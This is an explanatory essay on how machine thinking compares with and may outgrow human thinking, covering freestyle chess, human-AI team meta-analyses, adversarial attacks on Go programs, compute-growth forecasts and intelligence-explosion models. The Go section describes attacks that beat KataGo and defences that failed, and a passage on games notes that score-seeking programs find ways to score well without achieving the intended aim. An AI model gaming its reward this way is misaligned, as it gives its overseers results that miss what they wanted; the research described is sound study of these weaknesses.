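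IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) dates the point at which computers passed people at chess to an event in Bilbao in October 2004. In January 2005, four of Indonesia's best players met four programs and managed three draws in 16 games. That June, Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, drew one game against the chess computer Hydra and lost the other five. *The Year 2005 in Review* suggested that human players should start accepting odds, meaning a head start such as an extra pawn.

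That same month, Hydra did badly against people using computers in a "freestyle" chess tournament, where players may use any computer help they like. Its two machines, running on 16 and 32 processors, both missed the quarter-finals (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005). The winners were two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with American ratings of 1685 and 1398. They used three computers and beat teams of strong grandmasters (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005). In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov recalled that Hydra was no match for a strong player with a relatively weak laptop.

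Cramton and Stephen were presumably too weak at chess to improve on a program's moves by their own judgement. Their skill probably lay in running several machines, comparing the suggestions and deciding which lines deserved more analysis. The tournament doesn't clearly show how machines perform alone, though, because ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* notes that the larger Hydra had some human help.

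Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, studied far more games. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used a later program, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and a nearly equal number by computers playing alone. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often the moves matched Stockfish's choices, but slightly fewer than half when they were ranked by average error. Some of the computers may have benefited from having more time per move than the teams. Human–machine teams had a real but modest advantage in these years, and it depended on the measure.

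By 2014, a grandmaster's help could no longer make up for using a weaker chess program. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, Naroditsky describes a four-game match in which he used the 2008 version of Rybka, rated about 3050, against Stockfish 5, rated 3290. At those ratings, Rybka alone would have scored about a fifth of the points on average. Naroditsky lost the first two games. In the first, he followed a bad suggestion from Rybka without thinking and later rejected a good one. In the second, he held a level position for more than 50 moves, then quickly played a losing move that Rybka had briefly ranked first.

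Two games are weak evidence. A better test would give both sides the same program and add a human to only one. The end of the partnership therefore has no firm date, but it came after the big freestyle tournaments stopped in 2008, and Naroditsky's match suggests it was well under way by 2014.

Alpöge and Claude, whom Strogatz compared to a jockey and horse, look like a freestyle chess team. Chess gives some reason to doubt that such partnerships last, although steering a research project leaves more room for a person to contribute than choosing among a program's moves does.

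### Human–AI teams in other work

Outside chess, the best evidence on human-AI teams comes from experiments that measure the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

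On the outcomes that the experimenters measured, teams of humans and AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but usually worse than the stronger of the two partners working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended heavily on who was stronger. When people outperformed the AI, the team beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the team fell short of the AI (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments that Vaccaro and her colleagues describe shows both patterns with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

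| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Averaging the two judgements could never beat the better partner, so something else must explain the bird result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems they reviewed. Someone who is worse at the task than the AI will often overrule it when it is right or accept its advice when it is wrong, and Naroditsky did both in a single match.

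Teaming people with AI hurt performance on decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), but seemed to improve it when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain could have been chance, since it rested on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Creative work may suit teams because a person can supply the idea while the machine fills in routine parts. Explaining the AI's advice or stating its confidence made no significant difference.

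Most of those systems were older, specialised AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using almost entirely different studies.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | mostly not generative | generative |
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
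| Effect sizes behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The larger loss in 2026 doesn't show that teams have got worse, because the confidence intervals overlap. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the job. In 2024, only three experiments assigned the parts in advance, too few to tell whether it helped. The newer evidence is stronger but still exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers for the new review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

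Both reviews can compare a team with its better partner only on tasks that each partner can attempt alone, so they leave out research projects that neither could have finished separately, as the Riemann proof may have been. For the tasks they can cover, the outlook for teams is poor. Having a human check the machine's decisions helped most when the human was the better partner, and that will be true of fewer people as AI gets stronger. Dividing the work is more promising, but only while people still do some part of it better.

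### Human players improved as well

People got better at Go after machines surpassed them. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compares more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021 with the moves that KataGo, a superhuman program, would have chosen. The quality of human play had changed little for 66 years, but it rose markedly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, in 2016 and strong programs became available the next year.

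Professionals seem to have learned ideas from the programs that they could apply to unfamiliar positions, rather than just memorising moves. Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement when they looked only at the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Play also improved after move 20, by which point nearly every game had reached a sequence with no precedent in the data, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line.

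They also experimented more. Before AlphaGo, moves that broke with all previous games were clearly worse than other moves, scoring 0.61 points lower on the study's quality index. Afterwards the difference was only about 0.09 points.

A before-and-after comparison can't prove that AlphaGo caused all this. Cerioli and colleagues found that at least one change in professional play began earlier. They measured how strongly the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another, which they call tension. In professional games, tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008 as programs weaker than AlphaGo improved, peaked in 2016–2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. High tension isn't itself a sign of skill, since random moves produce a lot of it. People still seem to find these complicated positions harder than programs do. Human error rates climb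 through the middle of the game, while those of a mixed group of tournament programs seem to stay low.

AI may have improved human play in chess too. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024) examines 2.8 million decisions by elite players and argues that AI has enhanced human performance instead of supplanting it. Carlsen has called the program AlphaZero his "hero", and AI Impacts thinks the human rating record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs. Human play can therefore improve after machines surpass it, but it has not improved nearly fast enough in either game for people to catch up.

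### Hidden weaknesses

A program can be far better than any person on average and still lose to amateurs who know its blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to find mistakes in the Go program KataGo. It won over 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. Yet it lost to human amateurs, and KataGo beats even the best human players, so the two programs and the amateurs cannot be ranked on a single scale of strength.

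People could learn the approach, and it worked against other superhuman programs. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever*. People needed a machine to find the weakness but could then exploit it without help.

Go should be one of the easier fields in which to fix a program's weakness to adversarial attacks. The programs are much stronger than people, a player has only a limited set of legal moves, and training already consists of playing against an opponent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three remedies: training on examples of the weakness, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. The first two protected well against attacks the programs had already met,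 but none of the three held up against newly trained attackers. One attacker won 81% of its games against a defended program, although training the attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train that program.

The remaining possible cause is self-play. A program that practises against copies of itself may never meet positions that neither copy would choose, so it can keep misjudging them. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still listed these attacks among the imperfections of superhuman programs. It also gave the example of ELF OpenGo, which had beaten top professionals but often mishandled a pattern that teachers show to novices.

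An average score can hide failures on rare cases, and it is least reliable when an opponent is looking for those cases. A person will lose to KataGo in an ordinary tournament, but might beat it with access to the program and the means to search for its weaknesses.

### From games to general intelligence

Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the work on Chinook, said in Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* that he had always worked with games because they are fun and have easy rules. Fixed rules let a program calculate the result of any move exactly. In board games, both players can also see everything that matters. A manager deciding whether to enter a new market has neither fixed rules nor complete information.

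Machines can also practice in these fields with little at stake. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and a lost game used up only computing time. A surgeon or a diplomat can't risk millions of failures in order to learn, and simulations of their work are limited by what people already know about it.

Games also have an unambiguous score. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, programs that search for high-scoring strategies can discover ideas that no person had thought of, such as AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol. But such programs can also find ways to score well without doing what the score was meant to reward. This rarely happens in Go, because winning is the whole aim. It is harder to avoid when a school rewards teachers for exam results, or when someone trains a machine to teach, because a score captures only part of the aim of teaching.

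The other fields where machines have passed people suggest that not all three conditions are necessary. StarCraft hides much of the battlefield from each player, yet programs reached a high professional level. Naming what a photograph shows has no rules of play, and a program can't generate reliable labels by practising alone, yet machines passed trained people at it. Both tasks did have a clear score.

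The record so far suggests that machines are more likely to pass people next in fields where a machine can check its own work. Mathematics is one such field, because Lean can check proofs, and programming comes close when good automatic tests exist. The record gives no evidence either way about work without a clear score, partly because nobody could document a reversal there in the same way. Machines might be slower to improve at such work, or people might find it harder to agree that machines had improved.

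Game-playing programs are also narrower than the general models of 2026, which learn from human writing as well as from practice. A single general model can improve at many tasks at once. Machines could therefore pass people in several fields within a short period, whereas they passed people in draughts, chess and Go over more than two decades.

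## How fast the total thinking of each side can grow

Besides ability, each side's total thinking depends on how many thinkers it has, how fast they think and how many hours they work. Humanity can change these numbers only slowly, but a company with a capable model can raise them by renting more chips.

### What digital minds gain from hardware

Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about 100 times a second. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supposes that it takes 1,000 transistor operations in sequence to match one neural spike. Even then, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person and do a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes.

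This argument is about what physics allows, and current models are much slower. They produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that humans think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly eight tokens a second. A model that generates 100 tokens a second would be about 12 times faster, if its tokens were worth as much as a person's.

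A model can also run for all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as long as someone with a 40-hour job, and a company can start another copy whenever it has enough free chips. The total thinking is the number of copies multiplied by their speed and the hours they run. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, projects about a million copies running at 50 times human thinking speed. They would do as much thinking as 50 million people working the same hours, or about 210 million people with 40-hour jobs if the copies never stopped.

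The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has emphasised that copies can also pool what they learn. A neural network stores its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Copies with identical weights can each study different material, calculate how their weights should change, and average the changes. Every copy then benefits from what all of them studied. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections. A teacher has to put an idea into words, and the student has to reconstruct it. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information, whereas copies of a model with a trillion weights can exchange a trillion numbers.

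Developers already pool learning in this way during training, when thousands of chips process different parts of the data. Pooling what models learn at work is harder. A copy that spends a month in an accounts department doesn't automatically pass on what it learned, and the client might not allow it to. Epoch AI points out that if millions of digital workers could learn on the job and share the results, they would accumulate knowledge much more quickly than people and might soon acquire the skills they lack.

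### Where "600 times faster" comes from

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) used trends up to early 2025 to estimate how fast the machine side was growing. They measured it by AI research effort, which is the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much as all running AI systems combined.

MacAskill and Moorhouse start with training. Developers were using about 4.5 times as much computing power each year for the largest training runs, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third of the previous year's amount. Together, these trends multiplied effective training compute by more than 10 each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that developers use all this progress to make models cheaper to run, not more capable, and that running costs fall about as fast as effective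 compute rises.

Prices seemed to support the assumption. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens from a GPT-3.5 model. By early 2025, a model that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04 per million, a 500-fold fall in less than three years. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as a roughly tenfold fall each year.

If the computing power needed to run a model falls to a tenth in a year, the same chips can run ten times as many copies. The total computing power available for running models (inference compute) was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these could increase the number of copies about 25-fold a year (10 × 2.5).

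The human research workforce, adjusted for how productive researchers are, grows by at most 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster, because a 25-fold increase each year is growth of 2,400%, and 2,400 ÷ 4 = 600.

The figure of 600 depends on measuring growth over a year. Over a month, the same growth rates give increases of about 31% and 0.33%, a ratio of 94. Doubling times don't depend on the interval. At these rates, AI research effort doubles every 2.6 months and human research effort every 17.7 years, about 82 times as long.

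To show what such growth could do, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with 100,000 AI researchers, each as good as a human expert. The world has about 10 million human researchers, so the AI workforce would have to grow 100-fold to match them, and 80,000-fold to reach the number of people alive. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, an *N*-fold increase takes ln *N* / ln *g* years:

| Growth per year | Time to match 10 million researchers | Time to match 8 billion people |
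|---|---|---|
| 25 times | 1.4 years | 3.5 years |
| 5 times | 2.9 years | 7.0 years |

The lower rate is the paper's conservative case. It assumes that a lack of electrical power has stopped training runs from growing, that AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement, and that algorithms become only 2.5 times better each year while inference compute only doubles, for combined growth of 5 times a year. Cutting annual growth from 25 times to 5 times doubles the wait, because growing 25 times then takes two years instead of one.

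### The calculation with 2026 figures

The estimate for chips now looks too low. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch measures this capacity in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as two (*AI Chip Sales*).

The estimate for efficiency, however, was probably too high. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Counting the whole benchmark matters because newer models often use many more tokens to reach an answer, which can cancel out a lower price per token. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because hardware got cheaper and sellers competed. To isolate the effect of better algorithms,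 they looked at open-weight models, which any company can run and which therefore sell for little more than they cost to run, and removed the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about a factor of 3 a year.

The parity calculation needs this smaller figure because the growth in H100-equivalents already includes better chips. Combining that growth with the full fall in prices would count hardware improvements twice. A footnote by MacAskill and Moorhouse also implies a figure of about 3. Under the usual balance between a model's size and its training data, making a model *X* times cheaper to run takes *X*² times as much effective training compute. A tenfold increase in effective training compute would therefore make models only √10, or about 3.2, times cheaper to run.

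With chips growing 3.3-fold and algorithms improving threefold each year, the AI workforce could grow about 10-fold a year instead of 25-fold.

The price of a completed task would be a more direct measure, but the evidence on it conflicts. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports an estimate by Emberson and Roodman (2026) that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's own data don't establish any fall once he adjusts for quality. But his test is weak, because he had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. His data also include only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be the cheapest for their level of performance.

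Zhu has much more data on prices per token. He estimates that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, equivalent to a 1.7-fold efficiency gain each year. Prices didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026, but models could still have become more efficient in that time, because a shortage of chips can keep list prices up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the cost of renting a chip for an hour had risen by about 30% that year.

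The table repeats the example with each efficiency estimate and chip growth of 3.3 times a year:

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in AI workforce per year | Time to match 10 million researchers | Time to match 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.3 times | 3.9 years | 9.5 years |
| 1.7 times (Zhu, per token) | 5.5 times | 2.7 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 times (Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only) | 10 times | 2.0 years | 4.9 years |
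| 13 times (Emberson and Roodman, per task) | 43 times | 1.2 years | 3.0 years |

The third row is the best supported. The growth in the last row is too fast, because falling prices partly reflect cheaper hardware. But even with no gain in efficiency, the AI workforce would match all human researchers in under four years if the supply of chips kept growing at the same rate.

All these rows hold the ability of each copy fixed. In practice, companies have used much of their computing power to run better models rather than more copies of old ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year. At the lower end, growth in chips would barely keep the number of copies of these models constant, and at the upper end the number would fall. MacAskill and Moorhouse regard fixed ability as a cautious assumption, since a company would presumably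 run fewer, more capable copies only if it got more value from them.

### Why a copy may not be worth a researcher

The example counts 100 copies as 100 researchers' worth of effort, but researchers who work at the same time often duplicate one another's work. To allow for this in their estimates of technological progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research speed rises with the number of researchers to the power of 0.75, so 100 times as many researchers speed up research only about 30 times.

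Crowding might affect machines less than people. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that about half the apparent effect of crowding among people comes from falling average ability, because the most able people tend to become researchers first. The thousandth copy of a model is as able as the first. But identical copies may be more likely than people to have the same idea, unless someone gives them different information or problems.

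Extra copies also can't always make up for a lack of ability. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that standard models of economic growth imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game against "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who analysed and voted on moves that four world-class players had suggested.

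MacAskill and Moorhouse use that game to argue that their own estimate of the growth rate is too low, because more capable AI researchers could be worth far more than additional ones. The same reasoning favours people as long as the best people are better than the machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the trade-off as *C*^*γ* × *K*, where *K* is the computing power that runs AI researchers and *C* is their capability. If *γ* were 3, doubling capability would be worth as much as running eight times as many copies. Nobody has a good estimate of *γ*, and the paper calls the effect of capability on research effort the hardest part of its model to measure.

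A further problem is that research consists of many different tasks, and a machine may be able to do only some of them. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks depend on one another, so people have to do whatever the machines can't. If machines can do a fraction *α* of the tasks, then even an unlimited number of copies can multiply total research capacity by at most (1 − *α*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*)). Here *σ* measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the ceilings are:

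| Share of research tasks machines can do | Most that unlimited copies can multiply research capacity |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 6 times |
| 90% | about 370 times |
| 99% | about 130,000 times |

The exact ceilings depend on *σ*, whose value is uncertain, but most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few tasks. A company with far more copies of its models than it can use might see only modest benefits for years, then a very large increase when the models learn to do the remaining work.

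Some of the remaining tasks may involve laboratories and machinery. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the physical side of scientific research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital side by 2030. Delays in physical work limit what the extra thinking can achieve more than they limit the amount of thinking.

### How many AI workers today's chips could run

Growth rates don't show when the first 100,000 expert-level AI researchers will exist. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought parity would probably come within two decades and could come within a few years. They based this mainly on how fast models were improving at science, programming and longer tasks. Most tests of these skills leave out parts of a research job such as choosing a direction, coordinating with colleagues and waiting days for an experiment to finish.

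Computing power probably isn't what limits the machines' total thinking today. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that OpenAI had enough to run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate applies only to tasks the models could already do.

Epoch first estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million people. But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a skilled person an hour. By that measure, its daily output equaled that of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch combined the two methods to reach an estimate of 7 million people.

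Far fewer people work on AI itself, somewhere between thousands and tens of thousands according to *Counting AGIs*. If models could do the whole job of an AI researcher, companies might therefore immediately have more than enough chips for copies to outnumber these workers. The example's starting point of 100,000 could also be too low, since there might already be enough computing power for millions of copies when the first expert-level model arrives. But that model might need much more computation per task than GPT-5.

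Companies would have a strong reason to use these workers. Epoch estimates that, on tasks GPT-5 is able to do, it could do an hour of a software engineer's work for $1 to $10, while the engineer would cost $50 to $100.

### All human brains and all AI chips

Another way to compare the two sides is to count the raw computing power of the hardware, regardless of what models can do with it. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that 12 to 16 million were running. If 16 million were running, they could together perform about 3.2 × 10^22 operations per second.

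The figure for brains is far less certain, because nobody knows which details of a neuron's activity matter for thinking. A commonly used estimate is 10^15 operations per second. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gave a range from 10^13 to 10^17 for one of its main methods, which adds up the signals that neurons process. The table shows how this range affects the comparison. The last column assumes that chips continue to grow by 3.3 times a year from the end of 2025:

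| Operations per second in one brain | Total for 8 billion brains | Brains compared with chips, end of 2025 | When chips catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 8 × 10^22 | 2.5 times as much | autumn 2026 |
| 10^15 | 8 × 10^24 | 250 times as much | mid-2030 |
| 10^17 | 8 × 10^26 | 25,000 times as much | mid-2034 |

Estimates of how many operations per second the brain performs differ by a factor of 10,000, but this moves the date by less than eight years because the number of chips is growing so fast. On the middle estimate, the brains of 10 million researchers together perform 10^22 operations per second, and the chips running at the end of 2025 already had about three times that raw computing power.

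These figures favor the chips because they assume every chip runs at its peak speed. In its estimate of digital workers, Epoch assumed that chips running models achieve 5% to 30% of their peak speed, which would put the chips further behind by a factor of 3 to 20.

Equal computing power also doesn't mean equal thinking. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a brain gives only about 100,000 workers, whereas Epoch's method based on tokens gives 7 million. Some tasks evidently need much less computation than a brain uses. But for learning, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation as a person uses by adulthood. The hardware comparison is therefore useful mainly for showing that machines' computing power is large and growing quickly. It can't establish when machines will do more thinking than people.

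### How long the growth could last

All the catch-up times above assume that growth continues long enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought that the largest training runs could become about 10,000 times larger before reaching limits on power and other resources, probably within a decade.

Money may limit the supply of chips sooner. Epoch AI expects annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The leading AI companies can grow faster than the rest of the industry for a while, because five of the largest together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Once they use most of it, their growth will depend on total production. Epoch calculates that spending would then have to more than double every year to maintain growth of 4 times a year, which it considers feasible only if AI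 dramatically accelerates the whole economy. If spending stayed level, the stock of chips would continue to grow for years, but more slowly.

Electrical power imposes a similar limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the chips it tracks, more than 15 million H100-equivalents, would draw over 10 gigawatts (GW), not counting the rest of the data centre. Newer chips do more with each watt. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), while its power capacity grew from 0.2 to 1.9 GW. This implies that its computing power per watt rose by about a third each year. If all chips improved at that rate, increasing computing power 3.3-fold each year would still require about 2.5 times as much electricity each year. After four years, 10 GW would become about 390 GW, not far below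 the average electricity use of the United States.

The growth of recent years is therefore unlikely to last into the 2030s unless the economy changes a great deal. In the table of brains and chips, the middle date could come some years later, and the latest one is doubtful. The 100-fold growth needed to match human researchers is less at risk, because better algorithms can supply much of it without more chips.

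Not all computing power can run AI workers, either. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research, including training, and about half to run models for customers. A company that wanted more AI researchers could reassign chips that serve customers, but those researchers would also need chips for their experiments.

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, on current trends, developers would use up the available stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. A data shortage could slow the improvement of models, especially in fields where they can't generate useful practice material for themselves. This could delay parity, but it would do much less to slow growth afterwards, because companies could still run more copies of models they had already trained.

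### Whether people could keep up

The human side could grow by recruiting more researchers. Only about one person in 800 is a researcher, so raising the share to 1% would multiply their number by eight. But this would take decades of education, and the new recruits might be less productive on average. Such an increase could also be repeated only a limited number of times, and the world's population is growing by only about 1% a year.

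Embryo selection could make people more intelligent. Parents using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) would have several embryos tested and implant the one with the highest genetic score for intelligence. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated the greatest possible gains. They assumed that the genetic differences among one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of about 7.5 IQ points. The best of 10 embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 11.5 points. Choosing from 100 embryos instead of 10 would add only about 7 more points.

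Those figures require a perfect genetic test. With the tests available in 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated an average gain of only about 2.5 points. Tests have improved since then, but a couple may have fewer than 10 usable embryos, and most parents don't use IVF.

Even so, if every child gained 11.5 IQ points and the spread of scores stayed the same, the proportion of people with IQs above 145 would rise about ninefold. Since exceptional researchers contribute far more than average ones, this could increase humanity's research capacity considerably. But the first of these children would not begin research careers until the 2050s, and replacing the existing workforce would take several more decades. On the best-supported estimate above, the AI workforce would grow tenfold in one year.

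Shulman and Bostrom also considered breeding several generations of embryos in a laboratory before any child was born, which might be possible if scientists could turn stem cells from a selected embryo into eggs and sperm. Five rounds of choosing the best of 10 embryos might add up to 65 IQ points. Nobody has shown that this is safe or possible in humans, and the resulting children would still need two decades to grow up.

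Brain–computer interfaces could be used by people who are already alive. Existing implants mostly restore abilities that people have lost. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues reported that an implant let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly communicate at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. This greatly improved her ability to communicate but not her ability to reason, and there is no good basis for estimating how many IQ points such implants could add.

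A faster connection might not help healthy people much, because the limit seems to be inside the brain. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), estimated that people process only about 10 bits a second when they type, speak or play games, even though their senses take in vastly more. An implant could give someone quicker access to an AI system, but most of the extra thinking would happen on that system's chips. Whether it should count as human thinking would depend on how much of the work the person still did.

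## Whether AI research can speed itself up

The estimates of total thinking took the rate of AI improvement as given. For Good's argument to hold, machines that do AI research must raise that rate and keep raising it. Better AI supplies more research labour, but each further improvement takes more labour to find than the last.

### A model of the loop

Economists have an equation for how research turns into technological progress. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how other researchers have applied it to AI and where he thinks it misleads them. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful thinking it gets from a given amount of computing power, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then efficiency improves at the speed

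d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

where *δ* is the productivity of a single researcher.

The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures crowding among researchers. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if *λ* is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if *λ* is 0.6. MacAskill and Moorhouse used a value of 0.75.

The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0, a fixed team can improve efficiency by the same percentage every year forever. Any *β* above 0 slows a fixed team's progress. If *β* is 0.5, for example, the team's yearly percentage gain halves by the time efficiency has quadrupled. People have mostly avoided this slowdown by recruiting more researchers.

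AI offers another escape. Once AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power that runs them, *C*, multiplied by their efficiency, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into the equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

Efficiency now appears twice on the right-hand side, as a source of labour and as a measure of how many easy ideas have already been found. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*) if computing power stays fixed. This rate therefore rises as efficiency improves only if *λ* is larger than *β*. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before.

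If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. If *β* is 0.8 instead, each takes about 1.15 times as long. The table starts both cases, and the borderline between them, from a first doubling of six months:

| | *β* = 0.5 | *β* = 0.6 | *β* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.93 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 6 months | 21 months |
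| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 3.7 years | 5 years | 10 years |

A small difference in *β* determines whether the loop speeds up or fades. Even when it speeds up, it does so gradually at first, and ten doublings take almost four years. How explosive the loop feels to people living through it depends at least as much on how long the first doubling takes as on *β*.

The table also holds the number of chips fixed, to isolate what software can do alone. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes two other loops besides the software loop. In one, AI improves chip designs, and in the other, it helps manufacture more chips. If the supply of chips keeps growing for any reason, even the fading case in the model settles at a steady rate of exponential growth.

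Ord points out that this is strictly a model of a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because *A* measures how efficiently a system thinks but not how well. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that helped more.

### Generation time

In the accelerating case, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about seven and a half years. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, or asymptote. Nobody in the field seems to expect infinite efficiency, and Ord says so. The usual reading is that growth would follow the curve for a while, then reach some limit. Ord argues that even approaching the vertical line is harder than the equation implies.

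The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the time each loop takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, such as a week, only a limited number of generations can pass before any given date. Each adds a limited amount, so the curve can't become vertical however large the steps are. For example, a system whose improvement is proportional to the square of its ability would reach infinity in a finite time if it improved continuously, but if it improves in steps of fixed length, it grows faster than any exponential while remaining finite on every date.

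Ord proves that there is a vertical asymptote only if the generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains add up without limit. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but not fast enough, because their total grows without limit.

Large gains in ability can't give a loop a vertical asymptote if its generation times shrink too slowly. Ord compares two loops. One has no vertical asymptote because its generation times follow the second pattern, even though its ability multiplies by 2^*A* each generation, which is almost unimaginably fast. The other loop adds less ability each generation but has a vertical asymptote because its generation times shrink very slightly faster.

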